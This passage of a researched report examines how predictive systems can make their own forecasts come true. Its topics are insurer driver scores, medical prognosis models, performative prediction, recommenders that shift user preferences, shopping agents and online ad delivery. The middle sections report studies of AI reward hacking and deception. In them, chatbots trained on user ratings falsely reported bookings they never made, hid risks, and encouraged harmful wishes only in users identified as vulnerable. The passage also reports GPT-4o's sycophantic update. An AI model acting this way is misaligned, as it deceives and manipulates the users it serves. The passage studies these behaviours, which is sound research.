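These calculations assume that the platform fully controls what people do and cares only about squared error. A real platform would have less control and broader aims. But a weaker push would still produce the same pattern on a smaller scale, with more bad outcomes among the people above one half and fewer among those below.

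### The market in driver scores

Insurers buy scores that describe how people drive, and phone apps supply some of the data. According to Insurify's *Allstate Faces Data Collection Lawsuit from Texas Attorney General*, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, the apps Life360, MyRadar and GasBuddy shared driver data with Arity, an analytics company founded by the American insurer Allstate. Arity used the data to make "driving scores" and sold them to insurance companies. Insurers could charge drivers with poor scores higher premiums or refuse to cover them.

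Texas sued Allstate and Arity in January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), the state alleged that the companies paid app developers millions of dollars to build tracking code into their apps, and that they chose apps that already used location so that people would not notice. The code allegedly captured data every 15 seconds or less and fed a database covering more than 45 million Americans. Allstate replied, in a statement included in InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*, that Arity obtains drivers' consent openly and lawfully and that its work makes their premiums more accurate.

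In April 2025 a Texas judge ruled that the state could not sue Allstate Corp. or Arity 875 LLC there because neither had enough of a presence in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). But the law firm Daniel Stark describes the case against Allstate as continuing after Arity's dismissal, so it is unclear how much of the case survives.

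Drivers have also sued, and their cases have advanced further. In March 2026 a federal judge allowed 15 consolidated cases to proceed, according to Ban the Cams' *Allstate ordered to face privacy lawsuit alleging drivers were tracked through cellphones* (2026). The drivers accuse Arity of breaking federal wiretap law by monitoring their travel, speed and phone use. They also say it reported their driving inaccurately, sometimes when they were only passengers.

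General Motors collected data from cars, enrolling millions of people in its Smart Driver programme between 2016 and 2024. State attorneys general accused the company of selling the data to brokers, who resold it to insurers that used it to set and sometimes raise premiums. On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 35 states and the District of Columbia (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*). It must also limit the driving data it collects and get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing it. In May, GM had agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle a California investigation. A January 2025 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission bars GM from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

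No evidence shows that Arity, GM or any app maker pushed drivers to drive the way their scores predicted. The lawsuits are mainly about collecting and selling data without proper consent. The harms they describe come from the scores, either because a driver pays more or because the score is wrong. For example, a passenger whose phone records someone else's speeding has a misleading score, but no one has changed how that passenger drives.

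The market still has much of what Shmueli and Tafti's example requires, including customers who care about accuracy and phone apps that can send notifications. The strategy would be harder for Arity than for their imagined platform, because other companies run many of the apps that collect its data and Arity would need their help to influence drivers through them. It would also be less attractive, because Allstate has to pay when its own policyholders crash, although that is no reason to protect drivers whose scores go to other insurers.

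GM controlled both the car and the Smart Driver programme, but it promoted the programme as a way to become a safer driver. If the programme worked as advertised, risky drivers would have become safer than their earlier records suggested, making predictions from those records less accurate.

### Medical predictions that come true and do harm

A prediction can stay accurate while it harms people, even in hospitals, where doctors want their patients to do well. Doctors use statistical models to predict how patients will fare. When a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, they may reserve it for patients with a good outlook. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when such a rule harms patients without making the model look any worse.

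Their main example is hypothetical but based on realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre now treats patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would. As a result, more patients with fast-growing tumours die early, as the model predicted.

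Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well it ranks people. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The model correctly predicts those rates, and its AUC is 0.60. When the centre stops treating the fast-growing tumours, only 20 of those patients survive, while nothing changes for the others. The model now looks better, with an AUC of 0.71, because survival differs more between the two groups, even though 20 more patients have died.

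Squared error would not reveal the problem either. For the patients with fast-growing tumours, it falls from 0.24 to 0.20, as the yes-or-no formula implies for a score below one half. The problem would appear in the model's calibration, or how well its probabilities match the actual rates. The model predicted that 40% of these patients would survive, and 20% did.

But poor calibration doesn't prove harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, using it has made no difference to patients. Either the hospital treats people as it did before, or it changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. A model that helps patients must therefore lose some calibration too.

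Their general result concerns treatments that help at least some patients and harm none. If a hospital gives such a treatment only to people with a good predicted outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall, whatever the hospital did before and whether or not the model was accurate to begin with. The rule's effect on patients, however, depends on the hospital's earlier practice. It harms the people who lose the treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, and helps the people who gain it if the hospital used to treat no one.

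A hospital could also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a useful model because its AUC has fallen. When a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients it previously left untreated, those patients do better than the model predicted, which lowers the AUC.

The effect need not be small: in simulations for an earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) found harmful rules that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. But the mathematics covers a simple situation, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, a fixed cut-off for treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers did not measure harm in a real hospital. Doctors do use scores in this way. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, some scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile, but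 their use does not establish that those patients are harmed.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the damage could last. Its example is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model predicts a chance that low for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then get worse because they never receive the treatment. If ECMO machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out because it no longer treats them with ECMO.

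Even a careful hospital would struggle to count the patients harmed by self-fulfilling predictions. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, the prediction changes only the manner of death. Another patient with the same score might have lived with continued treatment. Both deaths look the same in the hospital's records and appear to confirm the prediction.

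The medical work also applies to platforms. A customer that judges scores by AUC can give a platform a reason to harm people it would protect if it were judged by squared error. Suppose the 50 highest-risk drivers in the earlier example had scores of 0.2 instead of 0.7, and the other 950 still had 0.05. Under squared error, the platform would do best by keeping every driver safe. But if it made those 50 have accidents and left the others alone, the AUC would rise from 0.57 to 0.76, while the average squared error for the 50 would rise from 0.16 to 0.64.

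## Can it happen without anyone intending it?

In Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, people at the platform choose to push users toward its predictions. A platform could also change its users without anyone choosing to. Engineers train software to improve a score, such as the share of clicks it predicts correctly, and the software can improve that score by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Researchers have studied when software does this, mostly with mathematics and simulated users.

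### Learning and steering

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. A video site that predicts you will like a clip puts it at the top of the page, which makes you more likely to watch it. A navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, and they fill it up.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Suppose 20% of a town will attend a festival if the forecast is zero, and attendance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the forecast. A forecast of 40% then produces an attendance of 40%. The three economists showed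 that a forecast that comes true in this way always exists if the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 and changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. They judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the behaviour that results from using it:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ is the model, D(θ) is the data people generate once the platform uses that model, and Risk is the model's average error on that data.

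If φ is the model in use today, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part of the formula is the error the new model would make if people kept behaving as they do now. Reducing it is learning, in the usual sense of finding patterns. The part in brackets is the change in error caused by people behaving differently under the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this part "steering". In the earlier driver example, the error fell from 168 to 29 after the platform pushed people, so steering contributed −139. The formula is the same whether a company steers on purpose or by accident.

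### What ordinary retraining does

Companies usually keep models up to date by retraining them on recent data. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day a group of users will watch, and queues that much video for them. On average, they watch for 10 minutes plus half the predicted number. A longer queue also makes their viewing times more uniform, so the variance is 100 minus twice the prediction.

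| Prediction (minutes) | Average viewing | Variance | Squared gap between prediction and average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 24 | 22 | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| 28 | 24 | 44 | 16 | 60 |

If the site starts by predicting 28 minutes, people watch for 24. It retrains and predicts 24, and people watch for 22. The next predictions are 22, 21 and 20.5, and they settle at 20, where people watch for exactly as long as the site predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

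A prediction of 24 would score better, even though it is two minutes too high, because it makes people more predictable. The model with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal. In this example, retraining moves away from that model, because each round fits only people's latest behaviour, without accounting for how a new prediction would change it. Retraining therefore doesn't lead the site towards the steering that would improve its score.

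But it has changed its users. With no queue they would watch for 10 minutes, and at the stable point they watch for 20. This would not show up in the site's own data, because the prediction matches what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Retraining settles here because each extra minute in the prediction adds only half a minute of viewing. If it added more than a minute, each round would move the prediction further from 20. In general, retraining always leads to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model.

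Finding the optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company would have to learn how people respond to many different models, but can check that a model is stable using only that model's data. Training is therefore unlikely to favour steering unless some part of it compares models after people have responded to them.

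### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out when that happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. A news site's algorithm could cause it by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining readers want. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

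They call an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve the score but the learning program behaves as if it would not. In their first test, a program forecasts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best forecast is zero for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, it adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and makes the other number exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable, in the next round.

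The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions, which the training was supposed to rule out.

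Programs with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Programs trained in large populations often failed the tests, especially when the intervals were short. The reward had not changed, but the selection process favoured copies that had improved their own conditions.

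One program failed even without this selection. It used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action earns. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although it too was meant to consider only the current reward. A program that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperation earns as much as defection or more, even though switching to defection would always earn more immediately.

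Krueger and colleagues also tried "context swapping", which moves the programs between copies of the environment at every step. If a program improves its environment, the next program placed there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the program that made the improvement. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten programs and the shortest interval, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

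The researchers then simulated a news site. Seeing an article at the top of the page made a reader more interested in that topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click and chose the top article accordingly. Over 20 trials, population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and their interests faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy only above 60%, so weaker programs did not exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work there.

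Krueger and colleagues built their simulation so that readers would change under any recommender. They found that a different training method can increase the change even when the engineers' stated goal stays the same. Companies do something comparable when they run several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the best figures after a few weeks. Krueger and colleagues did not study that practice, but it also compares versions after users have had time to change.

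### Recommenders that make users easier to please

Many platforms now train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, which rewards the software for changing users in ways that increase engagement later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested what this could do to simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, had argued in *Human Compatible* that algorithms could raise clicks by making people more predictable.

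The simulation represents a user's taste as a direction on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees, and the researchers made users' choices less random when their tastes were around 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from less random users, so it can increase engagement by moving people toward those tastes. The users also drifted toward tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

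Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over the whole series of recommendations. They then valued the items users chose in three ways:

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
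| The tastes users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

A company that looked only at engagement would prefer the long-horizon recommender, which scored 31% higher. But judged by their original tastes, the users got nothing of value from it. It had moved nearly all of them to the same small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less.

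The platform would not need to experiment on live users to get this result. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommender on a model of users that they had built from past clicks, it scored 6.40 for engagement and −1.24 by original tastes. (A version with a penalty for changing tastes did much better on the second measure.)

They chose the settings so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that this may not happen in real settings. People's tastes also depend on much more than what they expect from a feed. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

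Other simulations have used assumptions closer to evidence about real people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple Q-learning program learned to tamper with simulated users' political preferences. The program could do this because seeing opposing views made the users more partisan, an effect that Bail and colleagues had found on social media in 2018.

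### Accurate predictions that make people agree

A platform can also change its users when its software has no incentive to do so. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a platform that tries only to predict each user's opinion. In each round, the prediction influences what the user thinks, friends influence one another, and the platform uses the resulting opinions as its next predictions.

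Suppose two friends hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they talk, each gives a weight of 0.8 to their own view and 0.2 to the other's. Without a platform, they end up at 0.32 and 0.68. If they start each round by giving equal weight to their original opinion and the platform's prediction, they settle at about 0.37 and 0.63. If they give the prediction a weight of 0.9, they settle at about 0.46 and 0.54.

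The platform in this example only repeats people's most recent opinions, without changing them. But friends have already influenced those opinions, and the predictions carry that influence into the next round, where friends add to it. Wu and colleagues prove that stronger platform influence makes opinions more alike without changing their average, provided everyone has the same number of friends and is equally open to influence. As the weight on the prediction approaches 1, everyone comes to agree.

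Influence can also reach people indirectly. If the platform doesn't know someone's opinion and predicts the average of other users' opinions, that person's opinion can come to reflect the views of people they have never met. If the platform always gives one user the same prediction, whatever they think, it also shifts the views of others, including friends who ignore the platform. Wu and colleagues supplemented their proofs with simulations on data from the social network Pokec, but the opinions and the strength of the platform's influence came from their model.

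### Language models that learn from users' approval

A chatbot that learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can get better ratings by giving better answers or by influencing the person who rates them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round they trained it on highly rated and poorly rated conversations, then used the new version to generate more conversations.

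In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and they could not see whether the booking had gone through. The chatbot learned to report bookings it had never made. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows most directly how software can learn to change behaviour because the change improves its score.

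The most worrying result came from conversations about personal problems. The researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable": these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. The others rated sound advice higher. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and encouraged harmful wishes only in them. It did this even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

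No one had told the chatbot to look for vulnerable people. But it could earn the highest score only by treating them differently from other users, and the conversations contained enough clues to tell the two groups apart. Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original.

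Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. They also found similar problems in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice.

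A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

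The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited excessive agreeableness. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate approval and too little to users' satisfaction over time.

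Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it because of those results. Its release process had no specific test for excessive agreeableness. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to select it for release, so the trial was likely to have the same weakness as the training.

OpenAI's account documents an unintended effect caused partly by training on users' ratings. It does not establish that the model singled out vulnerable people or learned to change users to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues found that models singled out vulnerable people, but only in their simulations.

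### Agents that predict a purchase and then make it

A recommender can make a purchase more likely, but the user still has to buy. Personal agents can now buy on the user's behalf. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask".

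Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) says that the agent suggests ideas as well as helping people meet their goals. Once a user has shared a goal and Muse has helped to make a plan, it "advances the work on its own", according to a company statement quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. They used it most often for shopping, and their average purchase was over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

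Most people will use Muse for free, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov points out that Meta would also gain influence over which sellers people find. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, the technology writer Azhar (2026) also sees a possible conflict of interest, because a successful agent ends up "standing between you and everything you buy". Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), but a fee on sales is a separate source of income.

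The reported facts and plans above include no case in which Muse or Dots steered a purchase for its maker's benefit. What follows is an inference about what could happen when the same software both predicts what people want and buys it.

Suppose 100 people need washing powder, and an agent predicts that all of them want brand A. If they chose for themselves, 60 would buy A and 40 would buy B, so the prediction would be right 60% of the time. If the agent buys A for everyone and ten people send it back, the sales records show 90 satisfied buyers and the prediction looks 90% accurate, although 30 of them would have chosen B. If the company retrains the agent on these records, the agent will predict A with more confidence and learn little about B, because it never buys B.

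No one has to intend this result, and the company might believe it had come to know its users better. The harm would often be small, since many people don't much care which washing powder they use. It would be greater for insurance or a loan, where people may not notice a poor choice until much later.

A fee would add a financial motive. If the seller of A pays one and the seller of B does not, the 30 extra sales earn the platform money as well as making its predictions look more accurate. The seller of A would have little reason to complain, although it might also be paying fees on the 60 sales it would have made anyway. A subscription gives a company more reason to please the user, but OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that pleasing users can also cause problems.

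Asking users for approval would help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought has become cheaper, and requests a refund only once the user agrees. For a new purchase, approval is more informative if the agent shows several options. Someone who prefers brand B but sees only brand A may accept A to save time, and the records would not show that preference.

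### When no such incentive exists

Many prediction systems may never learn to change people. If a company trains a click predictor on stored data, scores each prediction by the next click, and does not choose between versions by their later results, training does not reward the software for changing what users will want next month. Krueger and colleagues' ordinary learners fit this description, and they almost never acted on the incentive.

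Training a system only on immediate rewards is less reassuring when influencing the user is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two exchanges, because the rating came right after the false or flattering answer. Training over as many as ten steps did not make them much more manipulative, apparently because the training became unstable. A purchasing agent would also get feedback quickly, since a sale counts as soon as the user keeps the product.

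Removing the incentive to influence users doesn't stop a system from influencing them either. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender still changed users' tastes, and Wu and colleagues' platform made opinions converge even though it was optimised only for accuracy. Because such software isn't searching for ways to change people, the changes will probably be smaller or less well aimed, but they can still be unwelcome.

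Weak influence is a stronger reason for doubt. In the video example, the best steering reduced the error from 60 to 56. Suppose predictions had only a tenth as much effect on both the length and the uniformity of viewing, while the stable prediction stayed at 20 and its error at 60. The best steering would then reduce the error by only about 0.01. If viewing times follow a bell curve, a company could distinguish a reduction of 4 from chance by comparing two versions on a few thousand users each. To detect a reduction of 0.01, it would need several hundred million users per version.

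## What happens in online advertising?

Advertisers are the main buyers of predictions on social media. Digital ads brought in 98% of Facebook's revenue from 2017 to 2019, according to *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025). Advertising is also where researchers can best measure conflicts between a platform and its customers, because ads are easy to test in experiments.

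The conflicts measured in online advertising differ from the one in Shmueli and Tafti's scenario. An advertising platform earns revenue by using predictions to decide who sees which ad, and it doesn't need to push anyone toward a forecast to prove the forecast right. But the advertiser may need to reach people other than those the platform predicts will respond, and users sometimes respond to ads that aren't good for them.

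### How a platform chooses an ad

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram first chooses a goal, such as views, clicks or purchases. It describes the audience it wants, sets a budget, and supplies text and pictures. Whenever someone in that audience could see an ad, Meta holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

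total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants. Suppose a tent maker bids $20 per purchase, a watchmaker bids $50, and their ads have the same quality score. If Meta predicts a 1% chance that the person will buy the tent and a 0.3% chance that they will buy the watch, the tent maker's bid is worth 20 cents and the watchmaker's is worth 15 cents. Meta shows the tent ad, although the watchmaker bid more per purchase.

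Most advertisers give Meta a budget and let its software set the bid for each user, so the software controls all three numbers in the formula. Meta doesn't report the individual bids or costs.

By 2026, Meta and Google also offered campaigns that automate much of the rest. With Google's Performance Max, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and material for the ads, and Google decides where they run and who sees them. The advertiser can suggest an audience, but Google may show the ads to people outside it. Meta's Advantage+ tools likewise treat many of the advertiser's audience choices as suggestions. The result depends more on the platform's predictions when the audience is broader.

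### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

An advertiser wants its ads to cause sales that would not have happened otherwise. These extra sales are the ads' incremental effect. A platform that targets likely buyers may produce few of them.

Suppose an advertiser can show an ad to 1,000 people in group A or 1,000 in group B. In group A, 10% would buy without the ad and 10.5% would buy with it. In group B, 1% would buy without the ad and 3% would buy with it. Showing the ad to either group costs $500, and each sale earns the advertiser $40 before advertising costs.

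| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Sales with the ad | 105 | 30 |
| Sales the ad causes | 5 | 20 |
| Apparent profit, if the ad gets credit for every sale | $3,700 | $700 |
| Actual profit from showing the ad | −$300 | $300 |

A system that targets likely buyers picks group A and causes 5 sales, when it could have caused 20. Its prediction that 10.5% of group A will buy is exactly right, so improving its accuracy would not change the choice. The sales report would also look excellent, and the advertiser might spend more as a result.

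Platforms have a practical reason to predict purchases instead of incremental effects. They can see whether someone who saw an ad bought the product, but they can't see what that person would have done without the ad. They can measure an incremental effect only by comparing groups.

The two aims don't always conflict. If an ad raised everyone's chance of buying by a fifth, it would cause 20 extra sales in group A and only 2 in group B, so the likely buyers would be the right people to target. The damage depends on how often the most likely buyers have already decided to buy. Facebook's loyalty prediction avoided part of this problem because it looked for buyers who might be about to leave.

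### What experiments have found

eBay ran the best-known tests in 2012, and the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis analysed them. eBay had been paying for ads that appeared when people searched for its name. When it stopped, almost all of those people clicked on the ordinary, free link to eBay instead. eBay then suspended its other Google search ads in about a third of the United States, and the economists found no statistically significant drop in sales. The ads did bring in new and infrequent customers, but eBay was spending most of the money on regular customers, who would have bought anyway.

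eBay's regular customers resembled group A, and its infrequent customers resembled group B. But eBay was already famous, and a little-known shop might depend far more on its ads.

An advertiser that compares people who saw its ads with similar people who didn't, instead of running an experiment, can greatly overstate the ads' incremental effect. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer checked such comparisons against 663 randomised trials at Facebook, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. In the trials, the median campaign increased outcomes such as purchases by 5%. The better of their two statistical methods put the median at 24%, and the other put it at 64%. Facebook had chosen to show the ads to people who were likely to respond, and the methods failed to correct for that choice even with such detailed data.

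Meta offers advertisers a randomised trial called a lift test, which Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Meta randomly assigns users to a test group, which can see the campaign, or a control group, which can't. People in the control group go through the same auctions, but if the campaign's ad wins, Meta removes it just before it would appear and shows the runner-up. Meta's software therefore selects people in both groups in the same way, so any difference in their later purchases comes from the ads.

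Burtch and colleagues checked whether the groups were alike in 3,204 lift tests from 2025. They compared 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numbers Meta uses internally to summarise a user's interests. The groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in only 0.16% of the comparisons. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, but the result is what one would expect from random assignment.

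A lift test measures only what a campaign caused among the people Meta chose to reach. If Meta chose group A, the test would correctly measure five extra sales, but the advertiser wouldn't learn that it could have had 20 in group B.

### Ad tests that compare different people

Advertisers also use A/B tests to choose between versions of an ad. Meta randomly decides which version each user is eligible to see, but its delivery software then chooses which of the eligible users see it. Because the software favours people it predicts will respond to that version, the two versions can reach different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this "divergent delivery" and show that it can reverse the result of a test.

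They use the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote attractive gardens or sustainable ones. Suppose the audience consists of nature lovers and decorating enthusiasts in equal numbers, and the "attractive" ad works better on both:

| | Attractive ad | Sustainable ad |
|---|---|---|
| Response among nature lovers | 10% | 8% |
| Response among decorating enthusiasts | 3% | 2% |
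| Response if both ads reach an equal mix | 6.5% | 5% |
| Share of nature lovers among those the platform reaches | 20% | 80% |
| Response the landscaper sees | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The landscaper would wrongly conclude that sustainability sells better, because the sustainability ad had simply reached a more responsive group. The report wouldn't show this, because platforms break results down by age and gender but not by the interests they use to choose viewers.

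Braun and Schwartz came across the problem in 2018, when they tested job ads for the City of Detroit. The city wanted to reach people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, and Facebook showed 14 ads to 96,150 of them. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. This gap is small, but gender was one of the few characteristics Braun and Schwartz could observe, and the audiences may have differed more in other ways.

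Burtch and colleagues had access to far more information and found the pattern too. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of comparisons exceeded the threshold, compared with almost none in lift tests. They argue that the pattern is intentional and useful, because it lets an advertiser see how each version would perform in a real campaign, where Meta would also choose the viewers.

That is reasonable if the advertiser only wants to know which ad to run on Facebook. But Detroit's recruiters wanted to learn which messages would work on posters and at job fairs, where no software would choose the audience. Academics who study consumer behaviour have the same problem. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests don't truly assign ads to people at random.

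Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both versions identical goals, budgets, bids, audiences and placements. They detected no imbalance in tests that met their strictest conditions, but only three of the 181,890 tests did. A search over two years found 17 more. Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will balance the audiences themselves, because that would mean showing ads to people less likely to respond.

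An ordinary A/B test has another weakness for an advertiser that wants its ads to cause additional sales. The test has no group that sees neither ad, and it counts sales that Meta can link to an ad, whether or not the ad caused them. The advertiser could therefore keep the version that reached more people who would have bought anyway and drop the one that would have caused more sales.

### Job and housing ads that miss part of the audience

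An advertiser may also care who sees its ad for reasons other than sales. An employer may want applications from both men and women, and US law forbids discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Facebook would deliver such ads to a broad audience when the advertiser asked for one.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and linked to real job listings. Facebook told the researchers the gender of the people who saw each ad but not their race. So they used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. A viewer's location then indicated their race.

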